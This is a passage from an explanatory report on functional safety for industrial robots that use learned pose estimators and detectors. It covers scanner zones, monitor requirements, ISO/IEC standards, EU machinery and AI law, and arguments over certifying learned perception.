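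A robot that makes one pick every ten seconds makes 360 an hour, so one dangerous failure per million hours is fewer than three failures per billion picks. The 96 successful insertions of the memory module would amount to 1.6 hours of testing at one insertion a minute.

### Keeping the estimator out of safety functions

The usual solution is to let the learned estimator guide the task while separate, simpler devices limit the arm's speed, force and reach. A fence with a monitored door keeps people out. Where there is no fence, a laser scanner near the floor can detect when something enters a set zone. It stops the robot for a trolley as well as a person, so it doesn't have to tell them apart.

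Engineers can calculate the size of the zone without knowing the object's pose. They commonly assume that a person walks at 1.6 m per second. If the scanner, controller and brakes together need half a second to stop the arm, the person comes 0.8 m closer in that time. The zone must extend at least that far beyond the arm's reach, plus an allowance for the person's outstretched arms and measurement error.

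Safety controllers also compare the arm's measured speed and position with fixed limits. If a pose estimate is 40 cm off, the arm moves to the wrong place at a permitted speed. The controller stops the arm if that place is outside the permitted space.

This separation does not help when the danger comes from the object. A casting can slip out of the gripper, or a sharp corner can point the wrong way, while the robot stays within all its speed and position limits. Changing the design often removes the hazard. For example, the robot can carry heavy parts only over a closed table, or put sharp parts down instead of handing them over. If no such change is practical, a person's safety depends on the estimated pose, so the estimator or a check on its output has to be part of a safety function.

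### What a monitor must show to be part of a safety function

For a pose monitor to count as protection, its developer must specify which pose errors it has to detect, how quickly it has to react and what safe state the robot must then reach. The safe state depends on the hazard, since stopping is safe when an arm is about to hand someone a knife blade first but does not keep a casting that is already slipping from falling.

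The monitor must also handle its own faults. If the camera freezes, an ordinary monitor may keep comparing the same image with the same pose and find a perfect fit. A safety-related monitor must detect that the image is no longer new, for example by checking a counter that changes in every frame, and stop the robot.

It must also be sufficiently independent of the estimator, which practically rules out residuals computed from the estimator's own keypoints.

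The monitor also has to miss few enough errors. The robot in the previous section produces 12.6 bad poses an hour, and its monitor misses 10% of them. Suppose only one bad pose in 1,000 would endanger someone, or about one every 79 hours. To keep undetected dangerous poses below one in a million hours, the monitor may miss no more than one dangerous pose in 12,600. Demonstrating this at 95% confidence takes about 38,000 dangerous poses with no misses. Chan's test of Meta Pose contained only about 4,700 bad poses at the 5-degree limit.

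The failure rate used to set a performance level describes breakdowns of the control system. By itself, it does not cover wrong judgements by software that runs as designed, so a monitor can run on hardware that meets performance level d and still miss one bad pose in ten. A geometric certificate could replace some of the statistical evidence, but the developer would have to show that its assumptions hold often enough.

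Many monitors can avoid these demands if they are allowed only to slow or stop the robot, not to override the scanner or restart the arm. If such a monitor fails, the other protection is unaffected. The monitor therefore needs no performance level, provided the hazard analysis doesn't rely on it.

### Standards for AI in safety functions

The main international guidance is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. A robot that uses a learned pose estimator and is guarded by a fence or a scanner is an example of the second. Nemko, a testing and certification company, points out that TR 5469 is a technical report, so it offers guidance, not mandatory requirements.

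Its successor, TS 22440, is meant to fill that gap. It has three parts, for requirements, guidance and examples. According to BSI, the British standards body, the series covers the same three uses of AI, as well as how security threats can affect safety. ISO/IEC registered the requirements part as a project in May 2024. According to the ISO/IEC project entry, the examples part was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. No part appears to have come out since.

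IEC TS 62998-1, a technical specification from 2019, covers sensors used to protect people, including systems that combine several sensors. It is relevant to a camera that detects hands near the gripper, but not to one that only locates parts.

### European law

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains that the two never apply in parallel, so a machine must meet the Directive if it reaches the market before that date and the Regulation otherwise. IBF Solutions reports that the EU recognized ISO 10218:2025 as a harmonised standard under the Directive on 7 September 2026, just over four months before the Directive expires.

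Some products must be assessed by an outside organisation, called a notified body, even if the manufacturer has followed every standard. Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026) summarizes the two new entries on the list of such products, which are safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, and machinery with such systems built in. The law firm concludes that any machine that uses machine learning for a safety function will need the outside assessment.

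The wording can also be read more narrowly. Developers usually train a pose network before delivery and then leave its weights unchanged, so one can argue that its behaviour does not evolve. Under either reading, an estimator that only guides the task should fall outside both entries, because it doesn't ensure a safety function.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, also has requirements for high-risk systems, but most of them no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved machinery to a different part of the Act. The European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. Until AI standards exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can use the AI Act's harmonised standards to show that they meet its requirements for high-risk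 AI. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that the Omnibus has been in force since 27 July 2026 and that the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements still apply in full.

The Omnibus also rewrote the AI Act's definition of a safety component, which helps determine what AI systems in machines the new requirements will cover. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. According to the law's introduction, systems meant solely for automation, convenience or better performance don't fulfil a safety function.

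The definition also includes components whose failure endangers people, whatever their purpose, and Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reads it the same way. A pose estimator for bin picking might therefore qualify if a flipped pose could point a blade at someone, even though the estimator seems to be pure automation. A manufacturer that calls its estimator "automation" would still need a hazard analysis to show that a wrong pose can't hurt anyone.

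### Two views on certifying learned perception

Industry and trade unions disagree about how soon independent assessment of AI systems should start. *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), an industry position paper, warns that companies and authorities may interpret some of the new provisions differently. The European Trade Union Confederation opposes any postponement. It says industry associations want to delay independent assessment until at least 24 months after the Commission has finished explaining the topic in its guide to the machinery rules.

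Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* uses an imagined accident to argue for strict rules. A forklift's AI system fails to recognize a person who steps out from behind a stack of boxes, so the emergency brake doesn't engage. The driver gets no warning, and no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. The article objects that machinery may have no AI-specific legal requirements until August 2028, and that voluntary standards can't replace legal requirements. EUROGIP is less critical. It says the Omnibus reorganizes the obligations, but that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes into the new requirements.

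There is also a technical case for certifying learned perception, because simple devices can't perform every protective task. A laser scanner can't tell a person from a pallet, and a forklift that braked for every pallet would be useless in a warehouse. A learned detector that recognized 99% of the people in the forklift's path could prevent many collisions that an unaided driver would not.

Such a detector would still be far from level d. If someone stepped in front of the forklift once an hour, the detector would miss a person every 100 hours, which is 10,000 times the permitted rate. It would probably miss people mostly in unusual situations, such as when a large box they are carrying hides them. A certificate could also lead people to rely on the brake and take less care. After the 2023 death, Kim reported public concern that robots may give people working nearby a false sense of security.

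The case for certification is therefore weak for most robot cells, where a fence or scanner already protects people and engineers can calculate how well it works. The case is stronger for the forklift, because the alternative is a driver without assistance. Even then, the manufacturer would need evidence that the detector reduces injuries in real use, and the warehouse should keep its speed limits and separate walkways.
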